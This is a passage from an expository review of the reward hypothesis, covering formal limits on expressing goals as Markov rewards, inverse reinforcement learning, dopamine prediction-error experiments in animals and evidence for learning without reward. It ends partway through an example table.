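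In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that a pair of numbers can represent such a goal if the agent compares the chance of safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. They add that one number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, if every dangerous shortcut adds at least 1% to the risk of a crash, a crash penalty above 100 keeps the taxi off all of them.

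A limit on an average breaks independence too. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. A quiet plan earns £20 a day and uses 10 units. A busy plan earns £30 but uses 14 units, which is over the limit, so the quiet plan is better. Now suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning and leaves the taxi parked on tails. The busy plan then averages £15 and 7 units a day, against £10 and 5 units for the quiet plan. Both are within the limit, so the busy plan is better because it earns more. Adding the same chance of parking to both plans has reversed the preference.

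The best plan is to choose at random, with a five-in-seven chance of a busy day and a two-in-seven chance of parking. This averages exactly 10 units and earns about £21.43. No single reward could make this the only best plan, because an agent maximising one reward never needs to randomise. Adding a second signal with a threshold does express the goal, but the agent is then no longer maximising one total. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a goal built from several rewards reduces to a single reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them.

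Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals' needs work like this energy limit, since temperature, water balance and acidity all have lethal limits. But overheating kills an animal whatever its average temperature would have been over the ways the day might have gone. If the state includes the animal's temperature, an ordinary reward can depend on it. So lethal limits alone don't show that an animal's goals break the axiom.

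It also matters whether the independence axiom covers the agent's own random choices or only chance in the environment. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy in rock, paper, scissors. Engineers who want unpredictable behaviour often reward it with an entropy bonus, which seems to violate independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restricts the axiom to chance in the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

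Goals that depend on history break the fifth axiom, but a reward can usually express them if the state includes the relevant history. Suppose the taxi should return from the airport by whichever road it did not take on the way there. No fixed reward for using the motorway on the way back can express this, because whether the motorway is the right choice depends on the outward trip. Including the outward route in the state solves the problem.

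Financial caution can work the same way. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2 million, and whether they should take the next gamble may depend on how much they already have. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot reproduce the standard formulas for this kind of caution across all possible histories, at least with a discount factor of 0.5 or more. But if the state includes the running total, each step's reward can be the increase in how useful that total is to the person.

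A penalty on variance, which measures how widely the possible results spread, is harder to express as a reward. Suppose each gamble's score is its average minus three times its variance. A certain £1 scores 1 and a certain £0 scores 0. An even chance of £1 or nothing has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25, which is worse than a certain £0. This violates the independence axiom, and enlarging the state cannot yield a reward that reproduces the whole ranking. But refusing a free chance of £1 is hardly sensible, so the problem here seems to be the goal rather than the axiom.

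Some instructions are about what an agent must remain able to do, such as "always be able to get back to the start". If the environment is known, someone could list the places with no way back and write a reward that penalises entering them. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward does this in every environment, so a reward that worked in all of them would need an enlarged state that includes a map of the environment.

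Abel and colleagues recommend checking what the axioms exclude before writing a reward function, and considering other ways to state goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several alternatives that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and logical statements about time.

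### When a step changes the stakes

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call an agent's preferences memoryless when the past does not affect how it ranks its future options. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, they prove that a plain sum of rewards is not always enough to represent such preferences. Each step may need two numbers, a reward and a multiplier applied to everything that follows.

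A board game shows why a plain sum of rewards can't express some goals. Suppose a player can land on a square worth 5 points, or on one worth nothing that doubles all later points. If 4 more points are to come, the first square gives 5 + 4 = 9 and the second gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the first is better. If 6 points are to come, the totals are 11 and 12, so the second is better. A plain sum would have to give the doubling square a fixed reward, but that reward would need to be less than 5 in the first case and more than 5 in the second. Yet earlier moves never change which later moves are best, since doubling every later score leaves the scores in the same order.

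A plain sum is enough only if preferences meet a stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Whether their result counts against the reward hypothesis depends on what "cumulative sum" means. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary from step to step between 0 and 1, so their version covers a square that halves later points but not one that doubles them. Enlarging the state also works, as it does for other goals that depend on history. If the state records whether the player has landed on the doubling square, each later move can earn twice as much.

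### A reward for anything at all

In the failures above, the reward had to rank every possible way of behaving. It is much easier to find a reward that makes one particular way of behaving come out best. Take any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a simple reward makes it optimal:

r = +1 if the agent does what the policy does, and −1 otherwise

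Like the clockwork mouse, a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off at 19 or above can be described as maximising a reward, with +1 for doing this and −1 for anything else. If the thermostat breaks and never turns the heating on, an observer can write a new function that gives +1 for leaving the heating off, and the broken thermostat maximises that perfectly too. So does a falling stone, if we count its movement as an action and give +1 for accelerating downwards under gravity.

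Anything that follows a fixed rule therefore maximises some reward, but this doesn't explain what moves it. The stone falls because of gravity, and it would fall the same way without the reward function, which the observer wrote afterwards by copying what the stone does.

The claim "this rat maximises some reward" is empty because it doesn't specify the reward in advance. Whatever the rat does, an observer can always change the reward function to match. The claim "this rat runs for food" does specify a reward, and it implies that the rat will slow down when it is full. If a full rat keeps running, that is evidence against the claim.

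This also explains why the description claim can look obvious to some people and false to others. If a reward only has to make the observed behaviour optimal, one exists for almost any behaviour, though a random or history-dependent policy may first need a larger state. The claim becomes substantial if the reward has to reproduce a whole ranking of better and worse outcomes, but for some goals no reward can do this.

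### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming it has one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions fits an agent's optimal policy, even when that policy is completely known.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. But very different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. A rat that takes the shortest route through a maze might be earning a point for reaching the food, losing a point for every second in the maze, or gaining a point for each step towards the food and losing one for each step away. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every route is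 then equally good.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences of their own. They looked for the reward that made the observed policy beat the alternatives by the most. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also added a penalty that favoured rewards concentrated in a few states.

More varied observations can help identify an agent's reward. A rat that is after the food will change its route when the food moves, whereas one that only wants to get out will not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing an agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can identify that reward. Their result assumes that the agent's choices are noisy in a particular way, with better actions more likely than worse ones.

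More observation of an agent doesn't tell us which reward it is pursuing unless we assume something about how well it pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Both accounts predict the same moves in every future game. More generally, any reward fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

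Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward also fails, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One has a planner that ignores reward and produces the observed behaviour. Another gives a point for each action the agent takes, as the thermostat's reward did. Any sensible pair also has an opposite that is barely more complicated, which reverses the reward and has the planner minimise it. To rule these out, the observer has to assume something they cannot learn from behaviour, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

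But some reward descriptions are more useful than others. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy and holds up better when the task changes. A list of a rat's turns no longer predicts its path once someone blocks a corridor. "It takes the shortest open route to the food" is shorter, and it predicts the detour. A reward function adds nothing to a description of the stone, because the law of gravity already predicts its every position.

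The thermostat falls somewhere in between. If we assume its goal is to keep the room at 19 degrees, we can correctly predict that the heating will run for longer when someone opens a window. But if someone holds a warm lamp next to the sensor, the heating goes off in a cold room, which we can predict only if we know how the switch works.

Usefulness in prediction is therefore a reason to say that the rat has a goal and the stone does not. But the reversed accounts make the same predictions, so to rule them out we still have to assume, sensibly, that the rat is fairly competent. Even then, a reward function that predicts the rat's route in a hundred mazes is a summary of its behaviour. To find out whether anything in the rat's brain works as a reward signal, we would have to take measurements there.

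## Do dopamine neurons carry a reward signal?

Many things change in a rat's brain when food arrives, including activity related to taste and chewing, so a researcher looking for a reward signal needs to know what pattern of activity to look for. Psychologists had worked out part of that pattern by the early 1970s, before anyone had linked it to dopamine.

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner model

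In the late 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after one cue, then presented a second cue together with the first. The same outcome followed the pair, but the rats learned almost nothing about the second cue. Psychologists call this blocking, because learning about the first cue blocks learning about the second.

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with monkeys. The monkeys first learned that cue A came before juice. They then saw A paired with a new cue, X, and on other trials saw two new cues, B and Y, paired. Juice followed both pairs. When the researchers later showed X and Y separately, the monkeys responded more to Y. The monkeys already expected juice from A, so the juice after A and X didn't surprise them. Timing can't explain the difference, because juice had closely followed both X and Y.

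In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into an equation, which in simplified form is

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in the strength of one cue's link to the outcome, and λ (lambda) is the maximum strength the outcome can support. ΣV is the combined link strength of all the cues present, and k depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

Let λ be 1 and k be 0.2. After training, A has a strength of 1. When X joins it, the total is already 1, so the error is zero and X gains nothing. B and Y both start at 0, so the first error is 1 and each gains 0.2. On the next trial their total is 0.4, the error is 0.6 and each gains another 0.12. They level off at 0.5 each.

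The equation also predicts that an animal can lose a response while its reward stays the same. If a rat has learned that two cues each predict one food pellet, it should expect two pellets when the cues appear together. A single pellet then produces a negative error, and both cues lose strength. Psychologists call this effect overexpectation.

The Rescorla-Wagner model treats each trial as a single moment. Temporal-difference learning computes the same kind of error from moment to moment, so any unexpected cue that signals juice also produces a positive error.

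### The 1997 finding

Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. In 1997 he and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, showed that the firing of many of these neurons closely resembled the temporal-difference error. The table uses a juice reward of 1 and ignores discounting.

| What happens | Predicted error | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|
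| Juice arrives unexpectedly | 1 − 0 = +1 at the juice | Fired a burst at the juice |
| Juice follows a cue that fully predicts it | +1 at the cue, then 1 − 1 = 0 at the juice | Fired a burst at the cue and did not change at the juice |
| The cue appears but the juice does not | +1 at the cue, then 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice is due | Fired a burst at the cue and fell below their usual rate when the juice was due |

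According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way. The proposal that these neurons carry the error is called the dopamine reward-prediction-error hypothesis. Researchers have since found similar signals in other species and with other tasks and recording methods. The hypothesis also passes the blocking test. Nasser and colleagues report that when the monkeys saw each cue alone, their dopamine neurons responded strongly to Y but not to X.

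Dopamine neurons respond more strongly to extra juice when it is worth more to the monkey. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, let two monkeys choose between gambles and fixed amounts of juice, and used the choices to calculate how much each extra drop was worth. Extra juice was worth most in the middle of the range. The researchers then presented three gambles, with small, medium and large amounts of juice, without offering a choice. The better outcome was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average, but the neurons responded to it about twice as strongly in the medium gamble as in the other two.

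Stauffer and colleagues derived a utility function from choices, and it predicted how strongly dopamine neurons responded, which behaviour alone could not have shown. The match was reliable only when outcomes were better than expected. Across all the neurons, the dips in firing after disappointing outcomes did not significantly follow utility, perhaps because dopamine neurons already fire slowly and have little room to slow down.

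### Turning the signal on and off

Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning. Blocking offers a good test. When rats already expect a reward from one cue, the reward produces no prediction error, so they should learn nothing about an added cue unless something else supplies that error.

In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with light through an optical fibre in the brain. Nasser and colleagues explain that the rats first learned that cue A predicted food, and then received the same food after A and a second cue, X, together. The researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons as this food arrived. When they later presented X alone, without stimulation, the rats responded to it more than rats normally do in a blocking experiment.

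Chang and colleagues tested the negative prediction error in 2016. Their rats learned that two cues each predicted one pellet, and then received two pellets when both cues came together. The rats got what they expected, so there should have been no error. But when the researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, the rats later responded less to both cues, much as they would have if the paired cues had brought only one pellet.

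One objection is that rats in blocking experiments may learn about X but fail to show it because A is so much stronger. In some experiments, rats did respond to X after A had been presented many times without reward. The weak dopamine response to X could then reflect the comparison between the cues rather than a failure to learn. But Steinberg's group stimulated the neurons only during training and saw the effect later, which is strong evidence that dopamine affects what rats learn.

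It is weaker evidence that dopamine carries value. Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing the flavour or other sensory features of a reward can also restore learning that blocking would prevent. The artificial burst could therefore have signalled only that something unexpected had happened, not that the food was better than expected.

### Problems for a single error signal

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, climbs steadily as rats approach a reward they fully expect. An animal that can predict every step should have no prediction errors, so some researchers think the rising dopamine reflects value itself, or motivation.

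The error theory can account for ramps if estimated value rises steeply enough near the goal. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.9 per step, but estimates value at 0.8 one step from the reward, 0.64 two steps away, and 0.8 times the previous figure for each further step. Moving from five steps away to four gives an error of 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.33, or about 0.04. Moving from two steps to one gives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.64, or 0.08, so the error grows as the agent nears the reward.

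Ordinary learning would gradually correct these estimates and remove the ramp, so this repair needs something to keep them wrong. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* proposes that the connections storing value in the striatum, the larger structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, fade at different rates in different regions. Where stored values keep fading, positive errors have to keep restoring them, so even a familiar reward can still produce a signal.

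Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. If a rat expects a drop of chocolate milk and gets an equally good drop of sugar water, the error in total value should be zero. Several groups have suggested that the brain keeps a separate value estimate for each kind of reward. The swap would then produce an error of +1 for sugar water and −1 for chocolate milk, and different neurons could carry each error. Separate estimates would also help explain why making one food less desirable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, a finding that Dudhabhate and Costa mention. The brain could give less weight to that food's estimate without relearning what every cue predicts.

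In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) argue that even this is too narrow. They presented a cue just after a reward, so the cue became linked to that particular reward and also came to signal its absence. Silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented both kinds of learning, but did not make the cue unpleasant or easy to ignore. They concluded that the brain uses dopamine errors to learn how events in general are related, not just to pass value from one event to another.

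Dopamine neurons also differ from one another. Some track movement, and even in 1997 a large minority did not fit the theory. The neurons that fit it best run from the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens.

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) shows how much dopamine responses differ between parts of the striatum. Mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre, for a drop of water. Some mice learned to look for the pattern on only one side, and made the other turn whenever they did not see it there. These mice were equally accurate on both sides, but dopamine in the outer part of the upper striatum responded only to patterns on the side they had learned about. Water still caused a large response there after patterns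 on the other side, even though the mice were just as likely to earn it. In the inner part of the upper striatum, dopamine hardly responded to water, even in untrained mice.

An error based on everything the mouse could have known would have been the same for both sides. Liebana and colleagues reproduced the results with a neural network that had several teaching signals, each updating only some of the network's connections.

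Differences between neurons could also be useful. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns a set of estimates that together represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An optimistic estimate that rises by 30% of each positive error but falls by only 10% of each negative one settles at 0.75. With the percentages reversed, a pessimistic estimate settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 then produces a negative error for the first estimate and a positive error for the second. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice do differ in the reward size at which they switch from dips to bursts.

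Parallel values and distributional coding both keep the prediction error but drop the assumption that every dopamine neuron carries the same one. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a response that doesn't fit one error might fit another.

### Looking back for causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a different theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, in which an animal learns by looking back instead of ahead. After something meaningful happens, such as getting food, the animal checks its memory for what usually comes before it. In this theory, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. A cue that seems to cause food becomes meaningful too, so it also comes to trigger dopamine.

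Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. Looking back, every drop followed a tone. Looking forward, only 10% of tones lead to a drop. The animal can get from one figure to the other with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

That gives 100% × 10/100, or 10%. If the sugar water stops, the overall rate of reward falls to zero, and so does the mouse's expectation. But the mouse updates the 100% only when a reward arrives, so it still remembers that rewards follow tones.

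Both theories can reproduce the 1997 patterns, blocking and the effect of stimulating dopamine neurons. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests on which the theories disagreed, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. These are six of them:

| Test | Temporal-difference prediction | Causal prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds | The response to it shrinks slightly | The response grows | It grew in every mouse |
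| The same mice get a drop after a longer wait than usual | A smaller response | A larger response | Larger |
| The delay between tone and reward changes from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | Little change | No significant change |
| The tone stops bringing a reward | The response to the tone disappears along with the licking | The response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
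| A second tone sounds before the first tone's reward has come | A dip | A burst, but a smaller one | A smaller burst |
| One cue leads to another and then to a reward, with dopamine neurons silenced from the second cue until the reward | Mice do not learn about the first cue | They learn, but more slowly | Every mouse learned |

The growing response to sugar water is especially hard to explain with the error theory, because the first reward should be at least as surprising as any later one. The mice licked eagerly from the start, so they did not have to learn to like the sugar water.

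But a temporal-difference prediction also depends on how the animal divides its experience into situations, which researchers can't observe directly. Jeong and colleagues tested conventional assumptions about this and acknowledge that they could not rule out every alternative.

### The replies of 2025 and 2026

One of the eleven tests added unexpected rewards between trials, and the dopamine response to the cue fell. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, ran a similar test with a control. Their mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour.

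In both groups, half of all the water now came after odour A, so looking back from the water to the odour before it would give the same result for each. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to A, and their dopamine response to A also fell much more than the other group's. Qian and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the causal model.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the result if the pause between trials has a value. The error at odour A is the rise in value when it appears. As an illustration, if A raises the value from 0.1 to 0.7, the error is 0.6. When free water might arrive at any moment, the pause is worth more, perhaps 0.3, and the error falls to 0.4. If an odour always comes before the extra water, the water is always at least a short delay away, so the pause is worth less than when the water comes without warning.

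The best version of the model assumed that mice keep an estimate of how likely the next trial is to start soon. Qian and colleagues designed the model's states by hand, which leaves it open to the objection that it could fit any data with enough adjustment. To address this, they trained a neural network with temporal-difference errors and gave it only the odours and rewards. The network reproduced the main results and developed similar internal states without being given them.

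In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), Qü, Tai and colleagues found further support using a task where mice chose between two water ports. One port gave water 75% of the time and the other never did, and the ports switched roles without warning. A single failure to get water could therefore mean bad luck or a switch. Models that tracked the probability of each possibility fitted both the mice's choices and their dopamine release better than models that did not.

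Another result from Qian's study is also a problem for the error theory. Odour A still brought water 75% of the time, so its value had hardly changed, but the mice licked less. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* proposes that licking in this task follows the dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's value. This explanation keeps the learning rule but changes the usual assumption about how learning leads to action.

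The laboratory that developed the causal model responded with new evidence in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave mice identical pairings of a tone and sugar water, spaced either one minute or ten minutes apart. Mice with one-minute gaps needed about 94 pairings to learn, while those with ten-minute gaps needed about nine, so both groups took roughly the same total time. Mice given only six pairings a day, one minute apart, still learned slowly, so having fewer rewards per day does not explain why the ten-minute group needed fewer pairings.

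The causal model predicts this pattern because its learning rate depends on the time between rewards. In standard temporal-difference learning, the researcher chooses the learning rate α. Burke and colleagues could improve the fit by scaling α to the gap between rewards, but the theory doesn't require this. Their rule also has limits, since with gaps of an hour, mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

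They also found that dopamine began to rise at the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but did not dip at the missing reward until after about 107. Under the error theory, once the tone has gained value, dopamine should already dip when the reward is missing. A version of the theory in which mice learn what causes a reward before they learn when it comes might explain the delay.

The causal model's most unusual prediction is that a reward can erase the memory of an absent cue. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues trained mice with two tones, then played tone A without reward until the mice stopped licking. Mice normally relearn such a tone within a few trials, but those that were rewarded after tone B over the following days relearned A more slowly than B. In a related experiment, silencing dopamine neurons during the rewards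 for B preserved the memory of A. A neural network of the kind Qian and colleagues used, which learns from prediction errors, could not explain the basic erasure effect.

Neither theory currently accounts for all of this. The error theory better explains why warned and unwarned rewards have different effects, and Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports new evidence for it from the brain's wiring. The causal theory better explains spacing and erasure. Each laboratory has mostly tested its own model's predictions, so the most useful next step would be for both to fit their models to the same full set of experiments.

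On either theory, dopamine released at a reward changes how an animal later responds to the events that preceded the reward. Experimenters can create or prevent some of that learning by switching dopamine neurons on or off. This meets the definition of a reward signal, at least in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens and for simple learned responses. Researchers still dispute whether the signal carries an error in value, an error about other features of the world, or a mark that an event's causes are worth learning. Dopamine signals also need not all concern reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes one that depends on which action an animal takes, regardless of the action's value.

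## Does the brain also learn without reward?

In every dopamine experiment described so far, the animals could get food or drink, so none could show whether a brain learns without reward. Tolman and Honzik's rats seemed to learn their maze without finding food there, but they may have been learning how to get out. Researchers can now look for learning without reward in the brain, before it affects the animal's behavior.

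In machine learning, unsupervised learning means finding patterns in data or experience without labels or rewards. A language model does something similar when it learns to predict the next word of a text. The visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, is a natural place to look for an equivalent in animals, because most of what an animal sees brings no reward.

### Mice in virtual corridors

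In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) held mice by the head on top of a floating ball surrounded by screens. When a mouse ran, it seemed to move down a four-metre corridor with part of a photograph of leaves or circles on the walls. One group of thirsty mice could get water in only one of the two corridors, for example the leaf corridor, after a sound that came at an unpredictable point. After about two weeks, these mice licked in that corridor before the water came, and much less in the other.

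Another group of mice ran through the same corridors for about as long and heard the same sounds, but they got no water there and were not thirsty. The corridor moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, so both groups saw much the same thing.

The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time. For each neuron, they measured how much its activity differed between the two corridors:

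d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much that activity varies. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, a neuron that averages 5 in the leaf corridor and 4 in the circle corridor, with a spread of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5 and counts as selective.

Many neurons in the visual areas nearest the middle of the brain became selective, whether or not the mice received water as a reward. This did not happen in three mice that had run through striped corridors instead, so time on the ball alone was not enough to produce the change.

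The researchers then added a corridor with a different part of the leaf photograph, which never brought water. The rewarded mice licked there at first and later stopped. Over the same period, their brain activity in the two leaf corridors became easier to tell apart. The same change appeared in the unrewarded mice, although they, unlike the rewarded mice, had nothing to gain from learning the difference.

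According to *Zoning out could be beneficial* (2025), an account from the team's own institute, Janelia Research Campus, the researchers struggled to explain the changes in their trained mice before they asked whether the task was necessary. Earlier studies had usually attributed such changes to the task because they appeared as the animals got better at it. The results from the unrewarded group make that inference unsafe.

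One change did depend on reward. In visual areas further forward, some neurons became more active as a mouse ran down the rewarded corridor, and their activity dropped sharply when the water came. In the new leaf corridor, these neurons were more active on trials when the mouse licked than when it did not. Zhong and colleagues found this activity only in the mice that had been getting water, and they interpret it as a prediction of reward.

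### How much did the unrewarded running help?

If unrewarded experience teaches a mouse to distinguish the corridors, it should make a later task easier. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 new mice run through the picture corridors for ten days without reward, while 7 ran through striped corridors and 5 had only ordinary running practice. All 23 then trained for five days with a water reward in one picture corridor. The researchers scored each mouse by how much more it licked in the rewarded corridor than in the other.

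On the first two days, the mice that already knew the pictures did clearly better than those with only running practice (P = 0.005 and 0.006, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ). The difference was borderline on the third day (P = 0.055) and not significant on the last two, by which time all three groups were doing well. The unrewarded running therefore gave the mice that knew the pictures a head start of about two days, but no lasting advantage.

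It is less certain that the mice benefited from having seen those particular pictures. They did significantly better than the striped-corridor group only on the second day (P = 0.035), and the researchers did not correct for testing on several days. If the groups did not differ, five independent tests would still produce at least one P value that low about 16% of the time. The recordings are stronger evidence that the mice learned about particular pictures, because stripes did not produce the neural changes.

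### A learning rule without a reward

The results do not show how neurons could learn to distinguish pictures without being told which differences matter. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, propose a mechanism that relies on the fact that objects usually stay in view for a while. A running dog produces a different image from one moment to the next, but successive images are mostly of the same dog. Leaving out a factor for the shape of the neuron's response, their rule for changing a connection is

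change in connection = η × input × [−dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄)]

Here η is a learning rate, z is the activity of the receiving neuron, z̄ is its recent average, σ² is its variance and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The term −dz/dt opposes rapid changes in activity, so the neuron comes to respond in the same way to images that follow each other closely. On its own, this term would eventually silence the neuron, because a silent neuron's activity never changes. The other term prevents this by pushing activity away from its average, which also keeps responses to different objects distinct. This other term is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together.

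The rule uses no reward or labels. Halvagal and Zenke used it to train an artificial network on unlabelled images, together with a term that stopped neurons in the same layer from duplicating each other. A simple classifier, trained separately with labels, could then identify the object in an image from the network's output 63% of the time, compared with 32% from the raw pixels. Without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27%.

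This shows that such learning is possible, but not that mice do it this way. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, compared artificial networks with recordings from mice. A network that learned to recognise altered copies of the same picture predicted the mouse neurons' responses slightly better than the same network trained to name objects, scoring 41% against 37%. A mouse's visual system therefore looks more like the product of learning without labels, though a category label is not a reward.

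### Two cues that predict nothing important

Animals can also learn to associate two events without reward. In 1939 the psychologist W. J. Brogden presented dogs with a bell and a light together 200 times, with no food or shock. He then paired one of them with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its leg at that cue alone. When he presented the other cue, dogs often lifted their legs at that too, although no shock had ever followed it. The dogs must have connected the bell and the light before the shocks began. Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning.

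An animal frightened of a light may also be frightened of an unrelated sound. To rule out this simpler explanation, *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories* compares three groups of rats. The first group received a sound paired with a light, and then the light paired with a shock. The second received the sound and the light separately in the first stage, and the third received the light and the shock separately in the second stage. If fear of the sound depends on both pairings, only the first group should show it strongly.

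In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played four ten-second sounds to 14 hungry rats and measured their dopamine.

| Stage | Sounds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning, 12 trials of each pair | A then B, and C then D | None |
| Conditioning, six sessions | B alone, and D alone | Two sugar pellets after B |
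| Test | A alone, and C alone | None |

In the test, rats with normal brain function spent more time with their heads in the food cup during A than during C. Food had never followed either sound directly, so the rats must have combined what they learned about A and B with what they later learned about B and food. Before the test, the researchers used a drug in eight of the rats to reduce activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but did not reliably distinguish between A and C.

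During preconditioning there was no reward, so if the sounds had no value to begin with, the temporal-difference error would be

δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0

at every sound. But dopamine rose at all four sounds, in both the nucleus accumbens and the inner part of the upper striatum. The responses shrank with repetition, which could simply mean that the sounds were becoming familiar. But the rats heard all four sounds equally often, and the responses to B and D shrank faster and further than those to A and C. The difference was that A announced B, and C announced D, while nothing announced A or C.

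Costa and colleagues tested this explanation in two further experiments. After training five new rats, they reversed the order of each pair, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, although the sounds were as familiar as before. With another six rats, they re-paired the sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to the second sound of each pair increased again, which suggests that the rats had learned which particular sound to expect. This increase took a few seconds to develop.

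A defender of the reward account could reply that new sounds are slightly rewarding in themselves. An ordinary reward prediction error would then be smaller for B than for A, because A would lead the rat to expect another interesting sound. This could explain the original result and even the reversal, but it explains the swap less well, because D was about as familiar as B and should have been about as interesting. Costa and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that animals will not work to hear cues trained this way.

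The rats had learned to collect food from the cup before the experiment began, so they may have expected sounds in that box to mean food. In the final test, the normal rats' dopamine responses to A and C were about the same even though the rats behaved differently, so the overall dopamine response did not show what made them look for food during A.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine causes animals to connect neutral cues, which the recordings do not show. Costa and colleagues cite work in which switching dopamine neurons on or off affected this learning. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* reports drug experiments in which rats received a dopamine blocker or salt water before the neutral pairings, a day before any shock. Drug experiments alone cannot show whether dopamine acts as a teaching signal or is just generally needed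 for learning, which is why Costa's recordings are useful. Together, these studies mean that evidence of dopamine's involvement in some kind of learning is not enough to show that reward is involved.

### Learning to repeat an action

Dopamine can also teach an animal to repeat its past actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of high or low tones, and go left or right for water. They found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, was related to the mouse's actions rather than to the reward it received.

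They call the signal an action prediction error, meaning the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action:

δₐ = a − A(s)

A(s) := A(s) + εδₐ

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse has just taken, A(s) is how strongly situation s predicts that action, and ε (epsilon) is a learning rate. Suppose a mouse twice hears the high tones and goes left. It gets water the first time but not the second. Both learning rates are 0.1, and all values start at zero.

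| Trial | Reward prediction error | Value afterwards | Action prediction error | Link from tone to left turn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
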